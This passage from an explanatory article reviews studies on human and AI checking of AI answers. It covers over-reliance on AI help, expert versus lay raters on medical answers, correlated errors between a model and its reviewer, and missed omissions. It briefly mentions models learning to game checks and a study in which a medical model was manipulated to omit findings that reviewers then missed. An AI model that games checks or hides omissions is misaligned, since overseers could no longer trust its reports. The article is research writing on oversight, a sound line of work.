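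A positive reaction doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed, and a developer who trusts the reviewer may stop looking for bugs. Trębacz named over-reliance as a new risk, along with the possibility that models learn to game the checks.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of AI assistance make raters more accurate and which lead them to copy the AI's mistakes. Raters from the site Prolific judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's answers. Higher-quality human raters had already supplied the correct labels.

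The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI was more accurate than the raters overall, but not when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Letting the raters decide those sentences therefore improved the total:

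| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One unaided rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of unaided raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided raters deciding the 280 unsure cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with raters who saw evidence deciding them | 91.3% |

To decide what kind of help to give raters, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups. One worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, ranging from search results alone to a full set of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. One of the nine saw arguments both for and against the sentence's accuracy. On the 280 uncertain sentences, only search results with quoted evidence significantly raised average accuracy.

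Evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict, which they weren't shown, was right. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as unaided raters. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, raters over-relied on the AI and did significantly worse than unaided raters. The opposing cases didn't cause over-reliance, but they didn't help either, perhaps because there was so much to read.

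By a later round, practice had raised unaided raters' individual accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output with the verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. Practice may also have contributed to the 91.3% accuracy, because that experiment was open to people who had taken part before. When practised but unaided raters decided the unsure cases, accuracy was 90.3%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably makes the gain look a little larger.

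If people check only the cases where the AI is unsure, they miss its confident errors, which matter more when the stakes are high. The reported percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and that about 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off, so no rater would have seen them. By the formula, a confident answer about a child's dose can still be worth checking, because a large $c$ makes up for a small $p$.

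More recent results are less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. The tasks were hard for current models, and majority votes of three unaided raters were 62.5% accurate, close to Claude Sonnet's 65.3%. Because the raters and the model made different mistakes, always knowing which of the two to trust would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

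The raters lost much of this advantage when they had help from the AI. In one version of the help, they saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. On detailed unsafe plans, it was 89.7% without help and 81.2% with it. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the drop.

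Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence did no better. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even with the best rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below always using the more accurate source. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker may have been an easier case, because its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

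The form of help still seems to matter. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared conventional explanations with "evaluative" help, which is meant to help people weigh options instead of recommending one. Participants had to decide which legal provision applied to a piece of online content. When the AI was wrong, those with evaluative help chose correctly 28 percentage points more often. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that cited its sources raised reviewers' accuracy on court cases by 5.3 points.

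Raters who find an error don't always record the correction, so a developer who wants it in the training data has to ask for it explicitly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, but they often left their own ratings unchanged.

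Raters may also check harder if they know what is at stake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A screen that shows the safe dose for the fever question could also include a note that a parent may act on the number.

### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

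Medical training doesn't guarantee that someone will find medical errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked AI researchers, students in medical training and medical professionals to look for errors in chatbots' answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. A separate group of medical experts then ruled on disputed passages, including ones that only GPT-5 had flagged. Measured against their rulings, the AI researchers had found 37% of the errors, the students 22% and the medical professionals 12%.

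The groups saw different answers, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random, so this isn't a fair comparison. But the AI researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. This difference may explain much of the gap, and it fits the earlier finding that reward models improved more when raters had search tools.

GPT-5 found 71% of the errors by the same standard. This score favors GPT-5 because the passages the experts ruled on were chosen partly from its suggestions. New runs of GPT-5 and Gemini that hadn't contributed suggestions did less well, but still far better than individual people.

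Cecil and Freedman also had fact-checkers judge the disputed passages using published sources. They paid the fact-checkers $30 an hour and the medical experts $130, and the two groups agreed on 73% of passages. For checking a dose that appears in a leaflet, four hours of a fact-checker's time may well be worth more than one hour of a physician's. A physician is probably the better choice when the question is whether a symptom can wait until morning.

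Expertise matters more for checking some steps of an answer than others. In *From Scores to Steps* (2025), experts and non-experts checked each step of medical calculations. Depending on the step, experts agreed with each other in 85% to 96% of cases, with non-experts in 67% to 91%, and with an AI checker in 78% to 98%.

Lay raters also struggle to tell better medical answers from worse ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) showed five physicians and ten lay people the same 90 answers from three leading models. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm. The lay raters scored all three models about equally on trustworthiness, clarity and how easily they could act on the advice. The study was small, and the two groups rated different qualities.

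### Hidden stakes and shared blind spots

Some dangerous errors occur in answers that nobody would send to an expert. When Cecil and Freedman applied their method to another medical dataset, one seemingly trivial error was in how an answer categorised cheese. The answer was about what to eat during pregnancy, when some cheeses carry a risk of infection. If the user had asked only which cheeses are soft, without mentioning the pregnancy, nothing in the conversation would have led a topic rule or a probe to flag it.

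An AI assistant may also miss the same errors as the model it checks. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and either model's. The overlap could be larger when a model checks its own work, and OpenAI's code reviewer is part of the same Codex model as the code generator. Suppose 5% of answers contain a serious error and the checker catches 80% of errors on average. If the two models' errors were unrelated, 1% of answers would still contain a serious error after the check. If the checker caught only half of this model's errors, 2.5% would.

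People and AI graders both often miss omissions. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), AI judges found most of the false statements that researchers had added to radiology reports, but undercounted missing findings when more than one was missing. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), researchers manipulated a medical model so that it left findings out of its answers. Two physicians and an AI judge flagged almost none of those answers.

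The reviewer needs the scan, the leaflet or a physician-written rubric to compare the answer with. Spending more hours rereading the answer wouldn't help much here, because nothing in a well-written answer shows what is missing.
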